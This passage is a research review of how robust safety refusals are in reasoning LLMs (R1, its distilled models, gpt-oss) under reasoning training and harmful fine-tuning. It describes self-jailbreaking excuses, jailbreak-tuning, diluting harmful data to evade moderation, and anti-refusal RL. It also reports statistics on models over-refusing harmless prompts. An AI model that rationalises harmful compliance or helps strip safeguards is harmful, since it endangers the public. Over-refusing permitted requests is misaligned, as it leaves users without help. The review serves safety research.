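Another measure in the same study was a toxicity score, from 0 to 100, for the text a model wrote when asked to continue a toxic passage. With a neutral system prompt, the average was 17.7 for instruction-tuned models, 20.3 for distilled models, 31.4 for models trained with RL and 41.9 for models that learned from worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning. Telling the models not to write anything toxic lowered the RL average to 20.9 but the supervised fine-tuning average only to 40.9. The distilled models differed widely, with toxicity rising from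 11.9 to 23.3 in the smallest but falling from 32.6 to 15.7 in the 7-billion-parameter one.

Reasoning models also refused harmless requests more often than instruction-tuned models did. On short, harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, instruction-tuned models refused 0.5% of the time, RL models 15.8%, distilled models 32.0% and supervised models 82.7%. A model that refuses almost everything would score well on a test that used only harmful requests, so tests need to include harmless requests too.

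### How training on mathematics can weaken refusals

Reasoning training changes many of the same parameters that produce refusals. A mathematics dataset shows a model working on each request until it reaches an answer, and a program that checks answers gives no reward for declining. If the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests as a side effect, nothing in this training corrects it. Reasoning training can therefore weaken safety unintentionally, much as fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data did in the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested.

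Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, measured this effect in models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. They gave the models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had a language model grade the final answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with a threshold of 2 for a successful attack. The attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning versions, though the low threshold means these figures include some mildly harmful answers. One of the affected models, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples.

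The reasoning models could still recognize the harmful requests, labeling 95% to 99% of them unsafe when asked to classify them. But in their chains of thought they often invented an excuse to help, for example that someone asking how to steal credit card details might be a security professional testing a shop's defenses. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. They found none of the phrases typical of these excuses, such as "maybe the user", in the training data for s1.1, so the model hadn't simply copied them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* adds evidence that the chain of thought affects whether a model refuses, since holding it fixed made the outcome much more predictable.

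There is a theoretical argument that RL with automatically checked rewards need not cause this damage. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, consider RL with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let $p_0(r)$ be the original probability of a type of response $r$, $g(r)$ its chance of earning the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

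$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_0(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'} p_0(r')\,e^{g(r')/\beta}}$$

If safety and reward are statistically independent, the average safety of the responses doesn't change. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request 90% of the time will still do so after training if refusing and answering have the same chance of reward. But if answering has a reward of 1, refusing has a reward of 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of answering by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and harmful answers rise from 10% to 45% of responses.

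Mathematics training never directly rewards answers to harmful requests, which seems to favor the first case. But the formula treats each request separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit of always attempting an answer could spread from mathematics problems to harmful requests.

Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 prompts from five safety datasets, and report that this kind of RL maintained or improved safety while improving reasoning. Their own training runs were much lighter than R1's, since they used grade-school mathematics and stopped early. Some of the RL models they tested also started from base models, which had few refusals to lose. But the affected models in Yong and Bach's study included some trained only with RL. The two studies used different models, prompts and graders, so it's hard to tell which difference matters.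 At most, they show that RL on reasoning can sometimes leave refusals intact. The toxicity results from Kini and colleagues suggest that it does less damage than supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

### Is the safety behavior erased or only masked?

Reasoning training might erase what a model learned about refusing, or it might leave that learning in place but stop it from controlling the answer. If the behavior is only masked, a small intervention should bring it back. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, April 2026) tested three such interventions.

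Adding safety reminders or examples of refusals to the prompt reduced the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model's harmful responses on the JailbreakBench benchmark from 33% to between 17% and 27%. However, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to between 75% and 81%. Disabling the parts of the network most specific to reasoning made the two models tested clearly safer, while disabling random parts did not.

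Third, they used light LoRA training to make each model's internal activations on harmful requests resemble those of the same model with its reasoning parts disabled. The training took 300 steps on one processor. The table shows harmful responses on two benchmarks before and after this training, along with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Started from a safety-trained model? | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
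|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No | 33% → 0% | 29% → 1% | 88% → 87% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 45% → 1% | 29% → 0% | 92% → 91% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | No | 23% → 0% | 21% → 1% | 94% → 94% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Yes | 43% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 93% → 91% |

The near-zero figures may slightly understate harmful responses, because Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench to choose settings and AdvBench to decide which parts of the network to keep. On a third benchmark, XSTest, the rate of harmful responses fell from 8–27% to 2–5%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed at 4% or below, so the models weren't simply refusing everything.

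Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training masks safety mechanisms without removing them. The best evidence for this is OpenThinker-7B, which was built on a safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the three R1 models improved just as much after light training, even though they had much less safety training to uncover. Light training may therefore work partly by adding a new behavior to a model that can already identify harmful requests. Yong and Bach obtained refusal rates above 95% by adding as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data for s1.1-7B, but that result may also come partly from new behavior.

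Measurements inside the models also give some support to masking. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with poor safety, an internal refusal signal drops sharply as the reasoning ends, and that cutting the reasoning short leads to more refusals. Some safety learning probably survives, but none of these studies shows that it is hard to remove. If a few hundred training steps are enough to make a model refuse, a similar number might be enough to undo that.

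### When safety survived later training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, first released in March 2026) found a case where later training did little damage to safety. It studied agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. Plaut trained four open-weight chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another model simulates the tools. The models first learned from pairs of safer and less safe attempts at the tasks, and then from pairs of more and less helpful ones.

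To measure how much safety remained, Plaut compared this sequence with training on safety alone and on helpfulness alone:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here $S$ is the average safety score on tasks held out from training. A persistence of 0 means that helpfulness training removed all of the safety gain, and 1 means that it removed none. Persistence averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across models. When the order was reversed, safety training erased nearly all the earlier helpfulness gains, with an average persistence of 0.11 or 0.04, depending on how far training could move the model.

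This doesn't contradict the findings on refusals, because most ToolEmu requests are legitimate and safety there means acting carefully rather than refusing. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't give the new dose. The safe response is to ask, but one of the models, before Plaut trained it, guessed. All four models scored poorly on safety at first, so Plaut measured whether newly taught caution lasted rather than whether the developers' original safety training did.

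The later training was also much milder than harmful fine-tuning. It rewarded finishing tasks, and an agent can be fairly helpful while staying cautious, whereas harmful fine-tuning directly rewards the behavior that safety training discouraged. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The result shows that later training doesn't automatically overwrite earlier safety training, but it gives little reason to expect refusals to survive an attack aimed at them.

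### gpt-oss had heavy RL and still refuses

Most of the reasoning models above had little training to refuse. gpt-oss had deliberative alignment as well as heavy RL, and it starts out much safer. OpenAI tested it on plain requests for prohibited content in eight categories, including hate, self-harm and violent crime. Depending on the category, 96.7% to 100% of responses from the larger model and 94.7% to 100% from the smaller one contained nothing unsafe. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, had the same range as the larger gpt-oss model. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to the requests, the figures were still 97.9% to 99.3% for the larger model and 96.0% to 98.2% for the smaller one.

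OpenAI's models now handle plain requests too well for such tests to distinguish between them, so the company also uses longer conversations that resemble real use. On these, the larger gpt-oss model's safety scores ranged from 96.7% for sexual content involving minors to 69.2% for advice on non-violent crime. It scored higher than GPT-4o in 10 of the 11 categories. These results can't be compared directly with R1's 30% on HarmBench, because OpenAI used its own requests, policies and graders.

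They also don't cover everything that someone running the model can read. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's chain of thought to look safe, because earlier research had found that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. The company warns that the chain of thought may contain language that doesn't meet its safety policies. DeepSeek did apply R1's safety rewards to the chain of thought.

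A model can therefore go through heavy RL on reasoning and still refuse harmful requests reliably at release. But gpt-oss was also trained with deliberative alignment, so its scores don't show whether the RL strengthened its refusals or left them unchanged.

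## What happened when DeepSeek-R1 and its derivatives were fine-tuned?

In two studies from 2025, harmful fine-tuning removed nearly all refusals from distilled R1 models. Neither study fine-tuned the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Perplexity and Microsoft did retrain the full model, mainly to make it discuss subjects the Chinese government censors. The models' behavior changed easily in all these cases, but the cases are weak evidence about whether RL protects refusals.

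### FAR.AI's test of a distilled model

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published its first results about two weeks after R1's release. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-70B and three closed models that customers could pay to fine-tune: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt.

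Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost 100% of the harmful requests, and Gemini had the highest StrongREJECT score, at 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. The distilled model no longer consistently refused any type of harmful request in the test. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, it answered even the most-refused request seven times and the next most-refused 15 times.

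These scores don't rank the four models by resistance to the attack, since the number of harmful training examples differed up to fiftyfold between them. This was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic screened customers' training data and Google did not. It's also unclear whose safety training the attack removed from the distilled model. DeepSeek built it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so many of its refusals may have come from Meta's training.

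### A higher score from a worse model

One version of the attack on the distilled model looked even more successful, with a harmfulness score above 93% and a refusal rate of 1.7%. But when Murphy and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and that its answers were much worse. They instead reported a lower-scoring version, after checking that it typically gave detailed answers, some with reasoning.

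The StrongREJECT formula shows how badly the grader misjudged the broken model. If 1.7% of responses were refusals and the average score was 0.93, the other responses averaged 0.93/0.983, or about 0.946. Their ratings for being specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$), each out of 5, must then have averaged

$$s + c = 8 \times 0.946 + 2 \approx 9.6$$

out of a possible 10. The grader gave nearly full marks to answers that human readers found clearly degraded. In FAR.AI's full paper, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, acknowledge that StrongREJECT doesn't assess whether answers are correct or comprehensive. A detailed, confident answer can score highly even if it is wrong.

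Someone who picked the strongest attack by score alone would have chosen the broken model, which had lost the reasoning ability that set it apart from a chat model. The evidence that the version FAR.AI reported kept this ability comes from reading its outputs, not from comparing mathematics or coding scores before and after fine-tuning. Only some of that version's answers included reasoning, so it may have lost part of the ability too.

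Refusal rates alone are even less informative. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, GPT-4 refused 52% of requests after one attack and 53% after another, but the harmfulness scores were 0.36 and 0.20. The second attack made the answers much less specific and convincing.

### The full paper did not include R1

In February, FAR.AI tested the full R1 only with jailbreak prompts. R1 seemed somewhat less robust to them than the other models, especially on non-violent crimes such as fraud. The team planned to fine-tune the full model for its next paper. *Illusory Safety* states that the attack can strip R1's guardrails, but its fine-tuning results are for the distilled model, not the full one.

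The full paper came out in July 2025, and Murphy and colleagues presented it at a conference that November. It covers nine closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and two small open-weight ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Neither version includes an R1 model of any size, so FAR.AI's published results don't show how the full R1 responds to harmful fine-tuning.

The paper shows that a model's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. GPT-4o reached a StrongREJECT score of only about 0.35 after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, with the harmful examples heavily diluted to get past moderation. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning brought all seven closed models in the main experiment close to the maximum score. Of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge, three kept roughly their original MMLU scores and GPT-4.1 mini lost some accuracy. Fine-tuning a closed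 model cost about $50 per job on average.

Newer models were not consistently harder to change. Murphy and colleagues found that training on harmful examples only, rather than on a diluted mixture, raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by about 50 percentage points. It raised the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by only 10 to 20 points, because the diluted mixture had already brought that model close to the maximum. The newer model therefore needed less harmful data to reach a high score. Google doesn't disclose how much post-training either model had, so this result is only loosely relevant to the hypothesis about training budgets.

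Qwen3-8B was the only reasoning model in the paper, and the team switched off its reasoning during fine-tuning and testing to match the other models. As with the Llama chat model, its harmfulness rose with more harmful data and more training. At the highest settings, all the attacks had about the same maximal effect. Qwen3-8B is probably a distilled model too, so little can be learned about heavy RL from this result either.

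### The Bristol comparison

In *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) fine-tuned a distilled R1 model and a chat model on the same harmful data. They then tested both on 100 harmful requests, after checking that none overlapped with the training data. An automatic grader missed many harmful answers, so they reviewed every output by hand. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

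| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2% | 96% | 94 | 7.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 78% | 70 | 3.71 |

Fine-tuning also changed the distilled model's chain of thought. Before fine-tuning, the model often recognized a harmful request in its first few steps and worked towards a refusal, although it sometimes revealed harmful details along the way. Afterwards, it rarely considered safety, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern. It sometimes took on the role of a professional, such as a cybersecurity expert, before answering. This resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found.

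The distilled model started out slightly safer and ended up less safe, and its rise was larger on both scales. With 100 requests per model, the final gap of 18 percentage points is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain all of it. These results could mean that reasoning models are easier to strip of their safety training, but the way Xu and colleagues counted failures might also explain the whole gap.

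Mistral often gave irrelevant answers to questions that needed specialized knowledge, and Xu and colleagues give this as the main reason its attack success rate was no higher than 78%. They counted these answers as failed attacks, but for the reasoning model they say they removed outputs where it had failed to understand the question. If they didn't do the same for Mistral, the comparison favored the attack on the reasoning model.

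A small number of such cases could close the gap. Mistral had 22 failures. If 12 were irrelevant answers and Xu and colleagues had excluded them, its ASR would have been 78 out of 88, or 89%. The gap would shrink to about 7 points, which chance could plausibly produce. If 18 were irrelevant, the ASR would have been 95%, almost the same as the distilled model's. The paper doesn't report how many were irrelevant.

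The starting figure of 2% is also uncertain, since Li, Si and colleagues measured roughly 30% for the same model on two other benchmarks. Different requests and graders could explain the gap, but it means the 94-point rise is specific to one test. Xu and colleagues also report only one result per model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Most importantly, the models differ in much more than reasoning. One comes from Meta's Llama family and the other from the French company Mistral, and they had different pretraining and safety training. Comparisons across families are risky because an effect can reverse from one family to another. Hossain and colleagues found signs that base and post-trained models differ in their resistance to tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have been a closer match because it shares a base model with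 the distilled R1.

The study offers better evidence that reasoning makes a model more useful to an attacker once its refusals have been stripped away. On some requests that the fine-tuned Mistral still refused, the distilled model broke the problem into parts and gave a full answer. This matters for misuse even if both models lose their refusals equally easily.

### R1 1776, a full-size model with its political refusals removed

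In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of the full R1. The original often refused questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, or answered them with the Chinese government's position. eWeek gives the example of a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price.

Perplexity started with about 300 censored topics and 40,000 prompts in several languages, then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to such prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains that these answers included chains of thought, which probably helped the model keep its reasoning ability. Perplexity says in the model's documentation, *R1 1776*, that it checked the result on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and language models as judges.

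Microsoft later retrained R1 too, both to unblock the same kinds of topics and to make the model safer. *MAI-DS-R1* compares Microsoft's version with R1 and R1 1776. The censored-topic test has about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and the safety test has 320 requests from HarmBench. Because Microsoft was rating its own model against a competitor's, the comparison between R1 and R1 1776 is more trustworthy than Microsoft's results in the last column.

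| Measure | R1 | R1 1776 | Microsoft's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored-topic prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of answers on those topics (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| HarmBench ASR, final answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Grade-school mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
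| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

Perplexity's fine-tuning removed almost all the political refusals and left most of the reasoning scores about the same. The largest loss in the table was in Chinese mathematics. A full-size model that had gone through RL therefore lost a trained refusal behavior and could still reason well. R1 1776 answered nearly everything, but its answers often scored lower on relevance than those of Microsoft's version.

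R1 1776 responded to harmful requests much as R1 did. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 4 percentage points higher, or about 13 of the 320 requests, which could be chance. R1's high starting rate comes partly from requests for copyrighted text, 75% of which it fulfilled. On HarmBench's standard requests, the ASR was 25.8% for R1 and 28.9% for R1 1776. Microsoft included about 110,000 safety-related examples in the training data for its version of R1, which had less than half the original's ASR. Fine-tuning could therefore make the full R1 safer as well as less censored.

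### Why political refusals are a different case

Perplexity could remove R1's political refusals without weakening its other refusals much, so the two kinds of refusal are at least partly separate. Political refusals depend mainly on the topic, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, while refusals to help with a crime depend more on what the user wants to do, since the same subject can come up in a harmless question.

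The political refusals also seem to come largely from R1's own post-training. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, censored only 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. Nearly all of V3's censored responses were evasive answers favorable to China, and only 48 were direct refusals. Using only prompts that R1 had censored probably exaggerates the difference between the models, but the gap is very large.

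Political refusals also differ from refusals about biological weapons in how likely the model is to have learned the answer. The facts that R1 withheld about Chinese politics are in newspapers and encyclopedias, so the base model had almost certainly learned them, and R1 1776 could give a good answer once the refusals were gone. A model that stops refusing to help with a biological weapon may still lack the specialized knowledge. The 40,000 prompts aren't a measure of how hard the political refusals were to remove, because Perplexity wanted accurate answers on hundreds of topics in several languages and didn't report the smallest amount of training that would have worked.

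Fine-tuning had not completely removed these refusals. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, built on the distilled Llama model, with a compressed copy that stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the original refused. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was running the compressed one in its paid service. The company fixed the problem by April 2025.

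Compression rounds the parameters slightly and doesn't target any particular behavior, so if it can bring refusals back, fine-tuning had probably suppressed them without erasing them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly concludes that R1's censorship is neither a thin mask over a neutral model nor a fixed part of it. The compressed copy still refused requests about weapons, human trafficking and fraud, in line with the full model's HarmBench results.

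### What this reveals about reinforcement learning

The distilled models show that learning to reason from examples doesn't make refusals hard to remove, but they weren't trained with RL. The full R1 was, and its political refusals provide limited evidence on whether RL protects what a model learned earlier.

Rager and colleagues found the same political refusals in the distilled 70-billion-parameter model, but not in the Llama model that DeepSeek had started from. The refusals were therefore almost certainly in the 800,000 examples used to train both R1 and the distilled models, which would mean R1 learned them before its final 1,700 steps of RL. Perplexity's fine-tuning later removed nearly all of the refusals, so those RL steps had not made them permanent.

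RL might still have made the political refusals somewhat harder to remove. The full and distilled versions of R1 1776 both ended up with almost none at full precision, but Perplexity didn't publish how quickly either one lost them.

The R1 family provides even less evidence about refusals of dangerous requests, partly because R1 lacked extensive safety training, as Marjanović and colleagues found. Neither FAR.AI nor the Bristol team compared the full R1 with DeepSeek-V3 under the same harmful fine-tuning. The cost of retraining a 671-billion-parameter model may explain why they used the distilled versions instead.

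## What did OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss show?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger of the two models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to near 0%, while scores held up on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The R1 studies had covered distilled models or political refusals, but OpenAI tested a full-size model that had gone through both heavy RL and extensive safety training. The result shows that such training doesn't make refusals permanent. It is still unclear whether it makes them harder to remove, because OpenAI didn't publish how much training or money the removal took.

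In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They mainly wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss, so most of their results concern its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues object to estimating misuse from how often a released open-weight model refuses unsafe prompts, as developers had usually done, because a determined attacker can change the model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized training data and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars. This attacker could do substantial extra post-training on gpt-oss but couldn't train an equally good model from scratch.

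OpenAI took the role of an attacker by continuing to train a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with the RL software it uses for its own reasoning models. Few outsiders have comparable software or experience, so this was a demanding test of how capable the model could become. It is less informative about how easily an ordinary attacker could remove the model's refusals, because OpenAI had better tools than most attackers but no reason to look for the easiest method.

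OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss in two ways. Anti-refusal training taught the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and is the only part of the study that directly tests fine-tuning robustness. Capability training was meant to make the model as good as possible at tasks relevant to biological threats or cyberattacks.

### Refusals fell to near zero

OpenAI removed the refusals with an additional stage of RL. Wallace and colleagues report that, with mild tuning of the training settings, this can bring refusal rates near 0% on unsafe prompts while maintaining the model's performance on benchmarks such as GPQA. The released model had responded safely to nearly all plain prohibited requests, though the two sets of prompts may differ.

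Once its refusal rate was near zero, the fine-tuned model also seems to have given useful answers. On Gryphon Free Response, a test that asks for long written answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused. After anti-refusal and capability training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI reports in the model card that all its versions of gpt-oss without refusals seemed able to bring together relevant information on every stage of creating a biological threat.

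OpenAI had used this procedure before, most recently on its closed model ChatGPT agent, to create "helpful-only" versions of its models. Removing refusals from a heavily trained reasoning model is apparently routine for the company, but four pieces of information are missing that would show how well gpt-oss resisted:

- **The cost.** The seven-figure budget belongs to the imagined attacker. OpenAI may have spent only a tiny fraction of that on removing refusals. In the model card, it says it left estimates of the cost for follow-up work.
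- **The number of training steps.** Wallace and colleagues don't give one for the anti-refusal stage.
- **A curve of refusals against training.** One chart follows the Gryphon score during the biology training, but OpenAI describes its horizontal axis only as linear in the number of steps. The rise also mixes lost refusals with improved ability.
- **A chat model under the same treatment.** OpenAI gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, but that is another reasoning model, and the published comparison concerns biology scores.

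The published result does not show whether heavy post-training makes a model harder to fine-tune in this way. It is compatible, for example, with gpt-oss needing 2,000 steps where a comparable chat model needs 20, which would suggest a substantial obstacle, and with both needing 20, which would suggest none.

The study rules out strong resistance, as Rosati and colleagues defined it, because refusals nearly disappeared within a budget that some attackers have. It doesn't provide $t^*$, the amount of fine-tuning at which the model became unacceptably harmful. The chat-model studies can't supply that figure, because they mostly used supervised fine-tuning on small sets of examples, whereas OpenAI used RL.

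### Biology scores rose mainly because the model stopped refusing

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model High in biology if the model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

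The capability training combined specialized biology data with practice using a web browser. The table summarizes how the resulting model did on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the baseline | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
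| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print (multiple choice) | 80% | Below | 1 point above | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The expert baselines are calculated in different ways. The 80% for Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, which all the models in the model card beat. The 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. On ProtocolQA, all the models scored below the median expert's 42%.

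Small differences in these scores mean little. Wallace and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals and note that some are several percentage points wide. OpenAI tested models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, so if a model answered each one once and scored around 36%, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge disappeared in the model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss and showed o3 first on that test too.

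SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. The model card describes a wider SecureBio evaluation, including agent tasks and manual testing, in which the fine-tuned model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

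Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from fine-tuning to removing refusals and to browsing. The safety-trained model often refused on only one of the four tests, Gryphon Free Response, where fine-tuning raised the score from about zero to above the expert baseline. Much of the knowledge must already have been in the model or available through its browser. The other tests consist mostly of harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, so removing refusals could raise scores only slightly. Browsing could still help by letting the model look up specialized facts.

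Laboratory troubleshooting was harder to improve. OpenAI added training data on errors in protocols, but the model still fell short of experts. Having the model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

### Extra training added little in cybersecurity

OpenAI also trained a version of gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system or program and find a hidden piece of text. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, which measured the share of challenges solved at least once in 12 attempts. Fine-tuning seemed to raise this share slightly, but the new score was within the original model's confidence interval and 3 percentage points below o3's.

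The models did much worse on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack requires a sequence of different steps. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with hints. The results in the two documents come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy.

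Browsing and removing refusals, which had helped most in biology, helped very little in the cybersecurity tests. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures were in general agent skills, such as managing time, using tools correctly and sticking with a promising approach. gpt-oss already had extensive training in these skills, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more training on security problems changed little.

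They also tried supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. To estimate how far simple persistence could take an attacker, they fitted a curve to the share of challenges solved at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failures. If $p$ is 10% and attempts are independent ($\alpha = 1$), success within 100 attempts is almost certain. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, those 100 attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones, and the chance of success is 65%. The team estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching a copy of open-source code for flaws,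 but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Heavy RL therefore seems to have left OpenAI little room to improve the model's cyber skills with more RL, but it didn't stop further RL from removing the model's refusals.

### Did filtering the biology data help?

With the refusals gone, the main protection left in gpt-oss was the filtering of its pretraining data. OpenAI had reused filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the data from several biology-related datasets.

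To see whether the reduction in biology data had made gpt-oss worse at biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had similar scores on general tests but hadn't had the same reduction. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same mixture of training data. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology, but it did about as well.

The result counts against the idea that filtering gave gpt-oss much protection, but one pair of models isn't enough to be sure. The models may differ in size, architecture and other training data, and an advantage from any of these could have hidden a loss from the missing biology text. Halving a dataset is also a mild intervention, since the remaining half may cover most of the same facts. The comparison mainly tests this halving and can't isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filters, because the paper doesn't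 establish that o4-mini was trained without them.

Wallace and colleagues draw a partly reassuring conclusion from the same result. If leaving out biology data made little difference, an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. They didn't test this, and they list as a limitation that putting the filtered documents back might improve the model more than RL did. Those documents could help a lot with a particular dangerous task while barely changing an average score across broad biology tests.

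### Marginal risk and absolute risk

OpenAI considered both the absolute risk of fine-tuned gpt-oss, which is how dangerous it is regardless of the alternatives, and its marginal risk, which is how much danger its release adds to what people can already do with other models. OpenAI concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss remained below High in biology and cybersecurity, and that it didn't substantially advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* similarly describes the net new harm from the release as limited.

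The marginal comparison is uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals. It used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past the rivals' refusals, and didn't give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model, and acknowledge that they underestimated the others' worst-case abilities. But this bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so it strengthens the conclusion that the release added little. The omission is more damaging for the study of fine-tuning robustness, because retraining Kimi K2 or R1-0528 in the same way could have shown whether some models lose their refusals faster than others.

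A rule based on marginal risk can also loosen over time. If each release may score up to 3 points above the best existing open model on some dangerous capability, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points without any release breaking the rule. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this concern about gpt-oss in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He thinks the model was smaller, cheaper and more effective than its rivals, but not by enough to block its release. He read one of OpenAI's biology charts as showing a potentially substantial jump. Even so, he considers the combination of an absolute and a relative limit reasonable, provided that OpenAI would have withheld the model if the results had been different.

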